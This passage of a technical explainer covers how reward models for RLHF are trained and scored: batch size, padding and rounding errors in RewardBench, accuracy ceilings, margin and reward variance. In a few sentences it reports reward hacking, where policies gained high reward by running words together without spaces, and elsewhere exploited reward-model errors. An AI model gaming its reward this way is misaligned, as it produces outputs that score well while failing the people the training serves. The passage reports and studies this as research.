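| Pairs | 4,096 steps, 10.24 million pairs | 256 steps, 10.24 million pairs |

Comparing batch sizes at an equal number of steps shows what a developer gains by putting more data into each update. Comparing them at an equal number of pairs shows how best to divide a given dataset into updates, which is usually the more practical question because preference data is limited. Wang and colleagues chose 10,000 pairs per batch, although 40,000 did better in the test, because they had only about 15 million pairs. This gave them 1,536 steps, whereas batches of 40,000 would have given them fewer than 400.

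For a single network and texts of similar length, compute is roughly proportional to the number of pairs, so runs with equal numbers of pairs use roughly equal compute. This doesn't hold for networks of different sizes. A 72-billion-parameter network needs about ten times as much compute per pair as a 7-billion-parameter one, so the smaller network can train on about ten times as many pairs with the same compute. Runs that use equal compute can still take different amounts of time, since large batches can make better use of many processors working in parallel.

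The learning rate, which sets how far the weights move at each step, complicates all these comparisons. With the same number of pairs, a larger batch means fewer steps, so at an unchanged learning rate the weights may not move far enough. A run with large batches can then look worse simply because its learning rate suits small ones. To compensate, developers often raise the learning rate in proportion to the batch size or to its square root. For a batch 16 times as large, the first rule makes the learning rate 16 times as high and the second makes it 4 times as high.

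When Wang and colleagues describe their batch experiment, they don't say whether they adjusted the learning rate. In a separate test, they found that the 7B model performed about equally well at learning rates from 0.000001 to 0.00001. Ouyang and colleagues also found little difference when they changed their learning rate by up to 50%. The learning rate is therefore a less likely explanation for the WorldPM result than the extra data, but ruling it out would require varying the learning rate at each batch size.

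The learning rate also usually changes during a run. For InstructGPT's reward model, it fell to 10% of its initial value by the end, and in TRL it decreases linearly by default. Loss often falls as the learning rate does, because smaller steps let the weights settle. At step 1,000, a run with large batches may be near the end of its schedule while a run with small batches still has most of its training ahead. If the large-batch run has a lower loss at that step, the schedule may be the reason, and the small-batch run may catch up.

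### Repeated data and memorisation

A developer who increases the batch size but keeps the same number of steps will eventually run out of new pairs and have to repeat some. Ouyang and colleagues found that their reward model quickly overfitted when trained for more than one epoch, and its loss on held-out data clearly worsened.

Repetition also explains why the model overfit within a single epoch when the pairs were shuffled. An answer compared with eight others appears in eight pairs, so it can contribute to eight updates per epoch. Keeping all the pairs from a prompt together reduces this to one. This also saves compute, because the network processes each answer only once. After this change, held-out loss and accuracy improved considerably.

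The change also reduced the number of steps. InstructGPT's reward dataset had about 33,000 training prompts, or around 516 batches of 64 prompts. If no answers tied, batches of 64 shuffled pairs would have required at least 3,000 steps, even with only four answers per prompt. Two runs that both report a batch size of 64 and one epoch could therefore differ about sixfold or more in their number of updates, and one could overfit while the other does not.

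Memorisation can push the training loss below the noise floor, which is the expected loss of a perfect predictor of the labellers' preferences on new pairs. InstructGPT's labellers agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. If they judged independently, the relation between agreement and label probability given earlier puts the floor between 0.380 and 0.446. A training loss of 0.30 on such labels would have to come at least partly from memorising individual labels, and a further drop in a third epoch would not show that the reward model had improved.

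These results date from 2022 and concern models based on GPT-3, so they don't establish how many epochs suit a current reward model. Further training can still improve a model after its held-out loss starts to rise. Ouyang and colleagues trained a language model on human demonstrations for 16 epochs. Its held-out loss worsened after the first epoch, but its answers continued to improve according to both the reward model and human judges. They trained the reward model itself for one epoch.

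### Batch size when scoring a finished model

A test program also processes texts in batches, and the batch size should have no effect on the scores. But a user of RewardBench, a public benchmark and testing tool for reward models, found that the same model had accuracies of 0.429, 0.476 and 0.480 on the same dataset at batch sizes of 1, 2 and 3. The tool's maintainers describe how they looked for the cause in Interconnects' *A case study in reproducibility of evaluation with RewardBench*.

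One check is to put five copies of the same text into a batch and compare their scores. A correctly implemented model scored all five copies at −1.1133. A model based on DeBERTa, an older type of language model, gave them scores between −2.74 and −1.98. The software library's DeBERTa code did not handle batches properly, but it ran without a warning.

Padding is a more common source of trouble. Texts in a batch have different lengths, so the program adds filler tokens to the shorter ones to make them all equally long, along with a mask marking the positions the network should ignore. A batch size of 1 needs no padding, but in larger batches the amount depends on which other texts are in the batch. A reward model's score is read at the end of the text. Many models use the same token for padding as for marking the end, so the program can read the score from the wrong position.

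Truncation causes a related error. When a text exceeds the maximum length, the program may cut off its end, including the marker at which the model learned to produce a score. The maintainers found that one model's inputs lost this marker even though they had set the program to add it. During training, TRL instead removes any pair in which either text is longer than 1,024 tokens by default. This avoids cutting texts short, but runs with different length limits then train on different sets of pairs.

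The maintainers turned truncation off and moved the padding to the start of each text, so that the last position always holds a real token. Most of the variation disappeared, but some remained. They measured accuracy on 985 prompts:

| Model | Batch size 1 | Batch size 5 | Batch size 20 | Margin at batch size 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A strong, correctly implemented model | 0.764 | 0.771 | 0.776 | 2.64 |
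| OpenAssistant, 1.4B | 0.590 | 0.599 | 0.600 | 0.82 |
| Beaver cost model, 7B | 0.452 | 0.456 | 0.461 | −0.16 |

The strong model's results at batch sizes of 1 and 20 differ by 11 of the 985 pairs. Sampling error cannot explain this difference, because both evaluations use the same pairs and weights.

The remaining variation comes at least partly from numerical precision. These models ran in a 16-bit number format, which keeps only about three significant digits. A processor may add numbers in a different order when the batch size changes, which slightly changes the rounding errors. The maintainers say one place these errors arise is in the method many modern networks use to encode each token's position. Using 32-bit numbers reduced the problem but did not eliminate it.

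Small errors affect accuracy more than they affect loss or margin. Suppose a rounding error changes a pair's score difference from 0.01 to −0.01. The loss on that pair rises by 0.01 and its score difference falls by 0.02, but the pair changes from correct to incorrect. The strong model's accuracy rose by 1.1 percentage points, while its margin fell by only half a percent, from 2.644 to 2.631.

Accuracy varied by about one percentage point for all three models in the maintainers' table, although the models' margins differed widely. This offers little support for the maintainers' suggestion that reward models with larger margins should be less sensitive to this noise. Sensitivity depends on how many pairs have a score difference close to zero, which the average difference doesn't show.

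The results with the original truncation and padding show that the average can mislead. In the maintainers' rerun, the Beaver model's accuracy rose from 0.431 at a batch size of 1 to 0.477 at a batch size of 5, a difference of 45 pairs, while its margin barely changed. Ties may explain this. If a prompt alone fills the maximum length, truncation removes both answers and leaves two identical texts. At a batch size of 1, these texts receive identical scores, and a program that requires the chosen score to be higher counts the pair as wrong. In a larger batch, rounding errors would break many of these ties, about half of them in favor of the chosen answer. The maintainers did not test this explanation.

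They conclude that an error of 1 to 3% is unavoidable in most accuracy results. They also warn that a common tool for splitting a test set across processors can add or remove examples, which also changes the result. Two reward models whose accuracies differ by one point may therefore be equally good if the developer scored them with different batch sizes or on different hardware. In their reinforcement learning experiments, Hong and colleagues had every reward model score one answer at a time so that padding could not distort the rewards.

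## The case for accuracy, and what it leaves out

Accuracy is easier to compute and interpret than loss. It requires only the labels and which answer in each pair the model scores higher. An accuracy of 75% means the model agrees with the label on three pairs in four. The scores don't have to represent probabilities, and any change that preserves their order leaves accuracy the same.

To see why, let f be any strictly increasing function, such as adding 100, multiplying by 10 or cubing. For any two scores r and s, f(r) is greater than f(s) exactly when r is greater than s, so applying f to the scores keeps every pair in the same order. Loss changes under most of these functions. Model P from the first section ordered three of four pairs correctly, with a loss of 0.557. Multiplying its scores by 10 raises the loss to 2.50, almost all of it from the one misordered pair, and dividing them by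 10 raises it to 0.664. Accuracy is 75% in all three cases. Accuracy also stays the same if the function differs from prompt to prompt, because each pair contains two answers to the same prompt.

Like accuracy, best-of-n sampling depends only on how the reward model ranks answers, so changing the scores without changing their order doesn't affect which answer is chosen. If each test pair consists of two answers sampled from the policy, accuracy equals the share of prompts for which best-of-2 sampling chooses the preferred answer.

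The more answers a reward model chooses from, the less closely its pairwise accuracy matches how often it picks the best one. Suppose people rank four answers A, B, C, D from best to worst. A reward model that swaps only C and D and one that swaps only A and B each order five of the six pairs correctly, but the first picks A and the second picks B.

Accuracy also limits the influence of any single pair. In a test set of 1,000 pairs, one misordered pair lowers accuracy by 0.1 percentage points, however large the score difference. The same pair adds 0.05 to the average loss if the difference is −50. Some evidence also supports using accuracy as a guide to the final policy. LMArena's *A New Benchmark for Evaluating Reward Models and LLM Judges* reports that accuracy predicted people's preferences among the trained language models better than the other measures compared.

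### RewardBench and RewardBench 2

Accuracy ignores the scale of the scores, so public benchmarks can use it to compare very different kinds of model. *Evaluating Reward Models for Language Modeling* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) introduced RewardBench, which tests ordinary reward models alongside language models trained with direct preference optimization (DPO). DPO trains a language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model, and an answer's score comes from how much more probable the training has made that answer.

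Each RewardBench item is a single preference pair, so random guessing scores 50%. The four main sections contain 358 pairs on ordinary chat, 456 on harder chat, 740 on safety and 1,431 on code and mathematics. A fifth section draws on older preference datasets and counts half as much as each of the others, partly because its labels are noisy.

These weights can decide which of two models ranks higher. A reward model based on Mistral 7B scored 76.9 overall, and a 70-billion-parameter Tülu 2 model trained with DPO scored 76.1. Without the older datasets, Tülu 2 would rank higher, with an average of 79.0 compared with 77.3 for the Mistral model.

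Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, made the test harder. For most prompts, the model now has to score one correct answer above three wrong ones, which lowers chance level to 25%. About 70% of the prompts are previously unreleased questions from real users, which reduces the risk that a model has seen them in training. The highest score they report is 84.1, for Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters. Its results by domain were uneven:

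| Domain | Prompts | What the model must recognise | Top model's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | The answer without factual errors | 84.6 |
| Precise instruction following | 160 | The answer that obeys a constraint, such as avoiding the letter u | 66.3 |
| Math | 183 | The correct solution | 77.6 |
| Safety | 450 | The right choice between helping and refusing | 96.7 |
| Focus | 495 | The answer that stays on topic | 98.4 |
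| Ties | 102 | Several equally correct answers | 81.2 |

The overall score is the unweighted average of the six domain scores, so one prompt in Ties counts nearly five times as much as one in Focus. Averaging over prompts instead would give this model 88.7.

The Skywork model is a plain Bradley-Terry reward model. *Human-AI Curation Synergy*, the paper on its series, attributes the results to careful selection of 26 million training pairs. Large language models acting as judges, including Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro at 79.5, rank below the Skywork model. These judges either pick the best of the four answers or rate each one from 1 to 10. A developer can calculate accuracy from either output, but not a Bradley-Terry loss to compare with Skywork's. The scores cover models available in 2025, so newer models may have scored higher.

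### Chance levels and ceilings

An accuracy of 60% is a weak result on pairs, where chance is 50%, and a much better one on groups of four, where chance is 25%. It covers a fifth of the distance from chance to a perfect score on pairs, (60 − 50) / (100 − 50), and almost half on groups of four, (60 − 25) / (100 − 25).

The two formats also differ in difficulty, even with the same answers. A group of four contains three comparisons between the correct answer and a wrong one. Let a be the share of these comparisons that the model gets right, averaged over all prompts. The model must win all three to earn the point, so its accuracy on groups of four can't exceed a. Each lost comparison makes the model fail at most one group, so accuracy can't fall below 1 − 3(1 − a). A model that wins 90% of the comparisons will score between 70% and 90%, depending on whether its errors are spread over many prompts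 or concentrated in a few. Malik and colleagues found that models scored about 20 points lower on RewardBench 2 than on RewardBench. The format alone could account for much of that drop, though the prompts and answers also changed.

Scores can also fall below chance. As a control, Malik and colleagues trained reward models on data with flipped labels, and one scored 6.1 on RewardBench 2. A model with 30% accuracy on pairs and no ties has learned something about the pairs, but in the wrong direction, because reversing the sign of its scores would raise its accuracy to 70%.

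Noisy labels put a ceiling on accuracy, just as they put a floor under loss. The best any model can do is pick the answer that most annotators would prefer, so the ceiling is the rate at which labels match the majority preference. If that rate is 75%, the ceiling is the same whether all pairs are equally uncertain or half are certain and half are coin flips. The loss floors of those two datasets differ, at 0.562 and 0.347. Accuracy therefore has the advantage that its limit depends only on the average rate of agreement with the majority.

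The rate at which two annotators agree fixes the ceiling less exactly. For independent annotators with an agreement rate of A, the earlier relation between agreement and majority labels gives

A ≤ ceiling ≤ (1 + √(2A − 1)) / 2

InstructGPT's labellers agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, which puts the ceiling on a reward model's accuracy between 72.6% and 83.6%. A reward model can agree with a labeller more often than a second labeller does, because it can learn the majority view while each labeller has personal quirks. Lambert and colleagues put the ceilings of some older preference test sets at 60 to 70% because annotators disagree. If those figures are agreement rates, the true ceilings could be as high as 72 to 82%.

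Noise also shrinks the differences between models. Suppose a model picks the majority answer on a share m of pairs, a share e of the labels contradict the majority, and the two kinds of error are independent. The measured accuracy is

m(1 − e) + (1 − m)e = e + m(1 − 2e)

If 25% of labels differ from the majority answer, a model that picks the majority answer 80% of the time scores 65%, and one that picks it 90% of the time scores 70%, so a ten-point gap shrinks to five. To avoid this problem, RewardBench uses pairs with a checkable difference, such as a bug in one of two programs, so a good model should in principle reach 100%.

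### How the choice of pairs sets the score

Even with perfect labels, accuracy depends on which pairs are in the test set. *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on its language models of that name, breaks accuracy down by difficulty, based on how strongly annotators preferred the chosen answer. Meta trained one reward model for safety and another for helpfulness. The table shows the safety model's accuracy on safety pairs and the helpfulness model's accuracy on helpfulness pairs.

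| Strength of preference | Safety model | Helpfulness model |
|---|---|---|
| Significantly better | 94.3% | 80.7% |
| Better | 76.3% | 67.5% |
| Slightly better | 65.7% | 60.9% |
| Negligibly better or unsure | 55.3% | 54.7% |
| All pairs | 64.5% | 63.2% |

The safety model orders 94.3% of the clearest pairs correctly, but its overall accuracy is 64.5% because most of the test pairs are close calls. If each category had the same number of pairs, the safety model would score 72.9% and the helpfulness model 66.0%. The gap between them would grow from 1.3 points to almost 7, even though neither model had changed.

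Annotators also agreed less about similar answers, which lowers the highest accuracy a model can reach on those pairs. An accuracy of 55% on pairs that annotators found nearly equal may be close to the best possible. The dataset also has a large effect on accuracy. The same helpfulness model scored 63.2% on Meta's helpfulness pairs and 80.0% on a set built from Reddit votes.

Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024), in *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, found similar variation inside a single dataset. They reproduced an early OpenAI project on summarising Reddit posts and trained reward models of three sizes, each with four random seeds. The validation pairs came from several rounds of annotation, called batches in the data. (These have nothing to do with training batches.)

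| Validation pairs | 1B model | 2.8B model | 6.9B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 62.8% | 66.9% | 68.9% |
| Annotation batch 11 | 50.8% | 60.3% | 65.3% |
| Annotation batch 13 | 77.1% | 70.8% | 74.5% |

The smallest model, with 1B parameters, did no better than chance on batch 11 but beat both larger models on batch 13. A developer who had only batch 13 would choose it, even though it is the worst of the three on the full set. Its accuracy varied by only one or two points between seeds, so a lucky run doesn't explain the result. The training pairs covered 47 combinations of the systems that wrote the summaries, and the validation pairs covered 241. One possible cause is therefore that many validation pairs were kinds of comparison the models hadn't been trained on.

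Huang and colleagues were surprised that accuracy was high at both the lowest and highest confidence ratings. The 6.9B model scored 79.5% at a rating of 1, 58.9% at 4 and 76.5% at 9. The rating probably doesn't measure confidence from low to high. It may run from a strong preference for one summary to a strong preference for the other, with indifference in the middle. The results include no pairs rated 5, which fits this reading. Accuracy would then rise with the strength of the preference, as it did in Meta's results.

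Length can distort the score in the same way as difficulty. In the WorldPM experiments, Wang and colleagues divided held-out forum pairs by whether the chosen reply was the longer or the shorter one. Early in training, a model was right on 82% of the pairs with a longer chosen reply and 57% of those with a shorter one. If a share w of the test pairs has a longer chosen answer, overall accuracy is

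82w + 57(1 − w)

The same reward model scores 74.5% on a test set where the longer answer is preferred in 70% of pairs, and 69.5% on one where it is preferred in half. A rule that always picks the longer answer would score 70% on the first set and 50% on the second, so the model beats that rule by only 4.5 points on the first set, compared with 19.5 on the second.

As training continued, accuracy on the pairs with a longer chosen reply stayed about the same, while accuracy on the others rose slowly. Suppose a later checkpoint reached 82% on the first kind and 62% on the second. It would score 72% on the evenly split test set, whereas the early checkpoint scored 74.5% on the uneven one. Someone comparing only these two scores would conclude that training had made the model worse, even though its accuracy had risen on one kind of pair and had not fallen on the other.

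The choice of test set can also reverse a comparison between two methods. *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) compares ordinary reward models with implicit ones, which take their scores from a language model's own probabilities, as in DPO. The researchers trained both kinds on the same data, starting from the same six language models. The ordinary reward models usually had higher accuracy on familiar kinds of answers and on paraphrased or translated ones. The implicit models did as well or better on mathematics and code, which were new to both kinds. The researchers attribute the difference to the implicit models' heavier reliance on the exact words of an answer.

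### What accuracy discards

Accuracy gives every mistake the same weight. Suppose two reward models each rank 10 out of 100 pairs wrongly. One scores slightly wordy answers above concise ones, and the other scores dangerous instructions above refusals. Both are 90% accurate, but a developer would much rather use the first.

Accuracy also doesn't measure the model's confidence, which affects loss. This difference may explain some of the conflicting advice about how long to train. InstructGPT's developers saw held-out loss worsen when they trained a reward model for more than one epoch. Malik and colleagues, who measured accuracy, found that a second epoch sometimes helped. With one set of data and settings, reward models trained for one, two and three epochs scored 60.0, 63.5 and 61.9 on RewardBench 2. Both findings can be true because a model can order more pairs correctly while becoming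 far too confident about the ones it gets wrong.

Definitions of accuracy differ in how they treat ties. TRL and RewardBench count a pair as correct only if the chosen answer scores strictly higher, so a model that gives every answer the same score has an accuracy of 0%. Razin and colleagues give half a point for a tie, which puts the same model at 50%. The rule matters most for judges that rate answers in whole numbers. If a judge orders 55 of 100 pairs correctly, misorders 15 and ties on 30, its accuracy is 55% under the strict rule, 70% with half points and 79% with ties excluded. For groups of four answers, Malik and colleagues give a rating-based judge one point divided by the number of answers tied for first place, provided the correct answer is among them.

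Sometimes two answers deserve the same score. "Red" and "green" are equally good answers to a request for a colour of the rainbow, but a preference pair has to label one of them rejected. Pairing "red" with a wrong answer doesn't help either, because it can't show whether the model scores "red" far above "green". In reinforcement learning, such a difference would push the policy towards always naming the same colour.

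The last omission is the most serious for reinforcement learning. Accuracy describes the pairs in the test set, and the policy may write very different answers. *Llama 2* warns that a reward model's accuracy can fall quickly when the policy changes and the reward model has not seen the policy's new answers. Huang and colleagues found an extreme case in two reinforcement learning runs with 1B models, where the policies earned high rewards by joining words into long strings without spaces. GPT-3.5, the judge, preferred their summaries to human-written ones less than 20% of the time. The reward model's accuracy on summaries with normal spacing could not have revealed this weakness.

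A milder form of the problem is bias towards a reward model's own model family. Malik and colleagues had reward models score answers from eight language models to 977 prompts. The reward models tended to rank answers from their own base model, or its close relatives, higher than other reward models did. A test set with answers from many sources can average out this bias, but the bias persists when the policy comes from the same family as the reward model, because all its answers are of the favoured kind.

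### What finer tests repair

Defenders of accuracy can reply that many of these faults come from reducing a test to one number. Reporting a separate score for each kind of pair solves the problem of overall accuracy depending on the mix of pairs. A developer who knows the accuracies of 82% and 57% can calculate the overall accuracy for any proportion of long and short answers, or give both kinds equal weight. Scores by strength of preference, like Meta's, also give some information about how serious the mistakes are, since errors on clear pairs matter more than errors on close calls.

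Subset scores can reveal a consistent bias behind a mediocre average. UltraRM, the reward model from the UltraFeedback project, scored 54.3% on RewardBench's safety section, close to chance. But it was right on only 18% of the pairs where the better response refused a dangerous request, and on 95% of those where the better response answered a harmless request that contained alarming words. It scored helpful answers higher almost regardless of the request. Subset scores are based on fewer pairs, however. One of RewardBench's subsets has 46, so a single pair moves its score by more than two points.

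Harder pairs help when two reward models both score 98%, because the test then has almost no room left to separate them. But it matters how the developer makes the pairs harder. For the factuality questions in RewardBench 2, Malik and colleagues compared errors that language models made on their own with errors that models made when instructed to. The spontaneous errors were harder for reward models to detect. A test built only from instructed errors could therefore overstate how well a reward model will catch the errors a policy makes on its own.

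More answers per prompt bring the test closer to best-of-n, where one overrated bad answer can spoil the choice. In the earlier example with answers A to D, checking only whether a model scores the best answer highest separates the two models with equal pairwise accuracy, but doesn't measure how they order the other three. On RewardBench 2, scores correlated closely with results in best-of-16 sampling, but much less with those after reinforcement learning.

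The Ties domain of RewardBench 2 recovers part of the information about confidence. Its score depends partly on whether every correct answer ranks above every wrong one, and partly on whether the gap between correct and wrong answers is larger than the spread among the correct ones. A model that scores the correct answers "red" and "green" at 5 and 4.5 and a wrong answer at 2 passes both tests, with a gap of 2.5 and a spread of 0.5. A model that scores them at 9, 3 and 2 ranks them correctly but fails the second test, with a gap of 1 and a spread of 6.

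The second test is invariant to fewer changes in the scores than accuracy is. Adding a constant to all the scores or multiplying them by a positive number doesn't change the result, but stretching only the top of the scale can. The test also doesn't check whether the gap between scores corresponds to the right probability, so a badly overconfident model can pass.

None of these refinements makes the test answers resemble the policy's. The developer has to sample answers from the policy and have people label them. Meta did this for Llama 2, collecting preferences every week on answers from its latest chat models. Each new set of pairs covers the answers the policy produces at that point, but further reinforcement learning can change those answers again.

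## The case for margin, and its dependence on scale

Accuracy is the same whether a reward model scores the preferred answer higher by 0.01 or by 10, whereas margin measures the size of the difference. The size matters because rounding errors can reverse small differences, and because a policy learns little from a reward model that gives all its answers nearly the same score.

Rounding errors grow with the size of the scores, though, so larger scores protect a pair from rounding only if their difference is large relative to those errors. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, neighbouring numbers are about 0.016 apart between 2 and 4, and 0.5 apart between 64 and 128. Scores of 3.1 and 3.2 stay distinct, whereas 103.1 and 103.2 both become 103.

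*Towards Understanding the Influence of Reward Margin on Preference Model Performance* (Qin, Feng and Yang, 2024) made an early case for larger margins, arguing that ordinary training teaches a reward model which answer is better but not by how much, which leaves most score differences close to zero. Qin and colleagues had GPT-4 grade the strength of preference in pairs from HH, a dataset of helpfulness and harmlessness judgements, and trained a reward model with these grades as a margin term in the loss. Accuracy rose from 60.8% to 61.7% on the HH test set and from 64.3% to 65.6% on pairs graded by GPT-4. These gains are no larger than the differences between random seeds in Huang and colleagues' summarisation experiments. Qin and colleagues also associate larger average margins with better models, but the models they compared ranged from 410 million to 13 billion parameters, so the larger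 margins may have come with greater ability.

### Why a policy needs separated scores

The argument from reinforcement learning is stronger. Suppose a policy can give only two answers to a prompt. It gives answer A with probability π = σ(θ), where θ is the number that training adjusts, and answer B otherwise. The reward model scores A higher by Δ. Then

rate at which the expected reward rises with θ = π(1 − π)Δ

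variance of the reward = π(1 − π)Δ²

| Probability of A | Score difference Δ | Rate | Reward variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.02 | 0.005 | 0.0001 |
| 0.001 | 2 | 0.002 | 0.004 |

Variance is low and learning is slow in both the second and third rows. Learning is slow in the second row because the scores barely differ, and in the third because the policy almost never writes answer A, even though the scores differ a lot.

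Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, prove a general version of this result. They define reward variance as the variance of the scores over answers that the policy itself writes to a prompt. It equals half the average squared difference between the scores of two such answers. If V is the average reward variance over the training prompts at the start of reinforcement learning, the time the policy needs to raise its expected reward by a given amount is at least

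constant × V^(−1/3)

Dividing V by 1,000 therefore raises this minimum time tenfold. The constant depends on the size of the improvement, the length of the answers, the network and the penalty for drifting from the initial policy. The bound holds for both the reward model's own scores and the true reward, however accurate the reward model is.

The proof starts from an earlier result that the gradient of the expected reward shrinks as the reward variance falls. A gradient that starts small could still grow quickly during training, so Razin and colleagues also show that the higher derivatives shrink, which keeps the gradient small for some time. The theorem assumes exact gradients and infinitely small steps. It gives only a lower bound on training time, so high variance doesn't guarantee fast learning.

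A second theorem shows that a more accurate reward model can make learning slower, at least for a simplified policy with a separate adjustable number for each possible answer. A perfectly accurate reward model can give all the answers nearly equal scores, which makes learning arbitrarily slow. Another reward model can give one good answer a high score and rank all the others in reverse. With N possible answers, it then orders at most N − 1 of the N(N − 1)/2 pairs correctly, an accuracy of at most 2/N. With 100 answers that is at most 2%, yet the policy quickly learns to give the good answer if it already gives that answer with reasonable probability.

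These are extreme constructions, and Razin and colleagues do not claim that accurate reward models are generally poor for training policies. At almost any accuracy, policies learn quickly with some reward models and slowly with others. For best-of-n sampling, which depends only on how the reward model ranks responses, they prove that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal.

### The experiments on reward variance

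To test the theory, Razin and colleagues used ArmoRM, a public reward model, as the gold reward model. They trained five reward models on preferences that ArmoRM labelled. The share of prompts whose answers came from the policy itself ranged from 100% to 0%, and the other answers came from the UltraFeedback dataset. They made a sixth reward model from ArmoRM by dividing its scores by a thousand on half the prompts. This kept the ranking of answers to each prompt but left the policy almost nothing to learn from on those prompts.

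| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Accuracy on UltraFeedback answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% policy answers | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| 0% | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| ArmoRM, shrunk on half the prompts | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| ArmoRM | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

They then used each reward model to train a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia language model for six epochs, with three runs per reward model. The shrunken version of ArmoRM raised the gold reward much more slowly than the less accurate models. In the first couple of epochs, one of the trained reward models even raised it faster than ArmoRM itself, although ArmoRM defined the gold reward. With longer training, the gold reward levelled off sooner under the trained reward models and could fall, because the policy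 exploited their errors.

After one epoch, reward variance had a correlation of 0.83 with the increase in gold reward. The correlation was −0.28 for accuracy on the policy's answers and −0.51 for accuracy on UltraFeedback answers. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, at 0.94. These figures come from at most seven reward models, and Razin and colleagues acknowledge that the correlations for accuracy are negative partly because one model was built to be accurate but slow to improve the policy. Among the five trained models, reward variance and accuracy on the policy's answers both fall from the first row to the last. Those five therefore can't show which property helped the policy, and the evidence that separates the two comes from the two versions of ArmoRM.

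A third theorem shows that the best reward model can differ from policy to policy, because a reward model that separates one policy's answers may give nearly equal scores to another's. In a further experiment, Razin and colleagues trained several Pythia and Llama 3.2 policies with four public reward models, whose RewardBench scores ranged from 65.4 to 90.9. The reward model that raised the gold reward most depended on the policy. The reward model with the lowest RewardBench score had the highest variance for every policy, and the policies' scores under it rose the most. Because it was inaccurate, however, it did not produce the largest gain in gold reward.

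Reward variance and the margin in a training log measure different things. Margin is calculated from labelled pairs, which may contain answers the policy would never write, and pairs in the wrong order lower it. Reward variance measures how widely the scores of the policy's own answers are spread, and does not depend on whether those answers are in the right order. Suppose a reward model scores four of the policy's answers at 0.9, 1.0, 1.0 and 1.1, and the test set pairs answers like these with gibberish scored at −5. The margin is about 6, while the reward variance is 0.005. A reward model that ranked the policy's answers backwards could have a high reward variance but a negative margin on pairs of those answers.

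### Which changes of scale the loss can detect

Multiplying a model's scores by a constant multiplies its margin by the same amount. If model P's scores are tripled, its four score differences become 6, 3, 1.5 and −3. Accuracy stays at 75%. The margin triples from 0.625 to 1.875, which makes the model look better, but the loss rises from 0.557 to 0.825, which is worse than chance.

The pairwise loss can detect this change because the Bradley-Terry model gives a score difference a fixed meaning: a difference of 1 always implies a 73% preference. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* examines Gaussian reward models, which lack this fixed scale because they predict a standard deviation along with each score. Their predicted preference depends on the ratio of the score difference to the combined standard deviation. A difference of 2 with a standard deviation of 1 for each answer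 gives the same probability, 92%, as a difference of 4 with standard deviations of 2. Doubling the scores and standard deviations doubles the margin without changing the loss, so margins from Gaussian models trained on preferences alone are not comparable between runs.

Even the Bradley-Terry loss stays the same if a constant is added to all the scores for one prompt, because the constant cancels within each pair. This holds even if the constant differs from prompt to prompt. Such constants also have no effect in many reinforcement learning methods. Razin and colleagues used RLOO, which compares each answer's reward with the average reward of the other sampled answers to the same prompt. They sampled two answers per prompt, so the learning signal for each was its score minus the other's.

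The constants can still matter when a developer normalises rewards. Razin and colleagues divided each reward model's scores by their standard deviation across all prompts. This makes the total variance 1, so a reward variance of 0.630 means that about 63% of the variation lies between answers to the same prompt and the rest between prompts. Large constants that differ between prompts would lower that share and shrink the differences the policy learns from. In further runs, the researchers instead divided by the square root of the average variance within prompts, which such constants don't affect. The relationship between reward variance and learning speed persisted.

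Scaling up rewards may not speed up slow training, even though multiplying all rewards by c multiplies their variance by c². In preliminary experiments, Razin and colleagues found that scaling did not change their results. They point out that when the variance is low, noise can dominate a gradient estimated from a few sampled answers, and multiplying the rewards amplifies the noise equally. Another likely explanation is that their optimiser, Adam, divides each update by the recent size of the gradients, which cancels much of any uniform change in scale. A single multiplier also cannot repair the shrunken version of ArmoRM, because reward differences on half the prompts would still be a thousand times too small relative to those on the other half.

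### Why the margin keeps growing

The best margin depends on the data. If 75% of annotators prefer answer A, the loss is lowest when A scores higher by ln(0.75/0.25), or 1.10. The chosen answer is then ahead by 1.10 three times in four and behind by 1.10 once in four, so a perfect predictor has a margin of

0.75 × 1.10 − 0.25 × 1.10 = 0.55

With 90% agreement, the same calculation gives 1.76. On a dataset where every pair has 75% agreement, a margin of 1.76 would be a sign of overconfidence.

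Training on single labels can push the margin past this value. Suppose a model orders all its training pairs correctly, so that every difference d is positive. Multiplying the scores by any number above 1 then lowers the loss on every pair, and no finite scale is best. Growth slows because the slope of the loss, 1 − σ(d), shrinks as d rises. In the simplest case, where training adjusts d directly at this rate, d starts at 0 and satisfies

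d + e^d = t + 1

after training time t. It reaches 4.6 at t = 100, 6.9 at t = 1,000 and 9.2 at t = 10,000. Each tenfold increase in training adds about 2.3 to the margin, although the ordering was already perfect near the start. On held-out pairs, the same growth enlarges the mistakes as well, as it did when P's scores were tripled.

When labels record disagreement between annotators, the loss is lowest at a finite margin. If four of five annotators prefer A, a soft label of 0.8 puts the lowest loss at a difference of 1.39. With a hard label, which records only the majority's choice, the loss keeps falling as the difference grows. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling* (2026) compares the two on the same data and reports larger margins with hard labels. The table gives results on RewardBench for reward models with 1 and 8 billion parameters. Cross-entropy here is the same quantity as the pairwise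 loss.

| Training data and model size | Accuracy, soft labels | Accuracy, hard labels | Cross-entropy, soft labels | Cross-entropy, hard labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref, 1B | 44.7% | 58.6% | 0.726 | 1.130 |
| HelpSteer2, 1B | 72.2% | 73.5% | 0.596 | 0.582 |
| HelpSteer3, 1B | 69.1% | 64.8% | 0.814 | 0.895 |
| PersonalLLM, 1B | 71.3% | 68.6% | 0.722 | 1.276 |
| MultiPref, 8B | 72.6% | 69.0% | 0.584 | 0.899 |
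| HelpSteer2, 8B | 87.1% | 85.1% | 0.416 | 0.438 |

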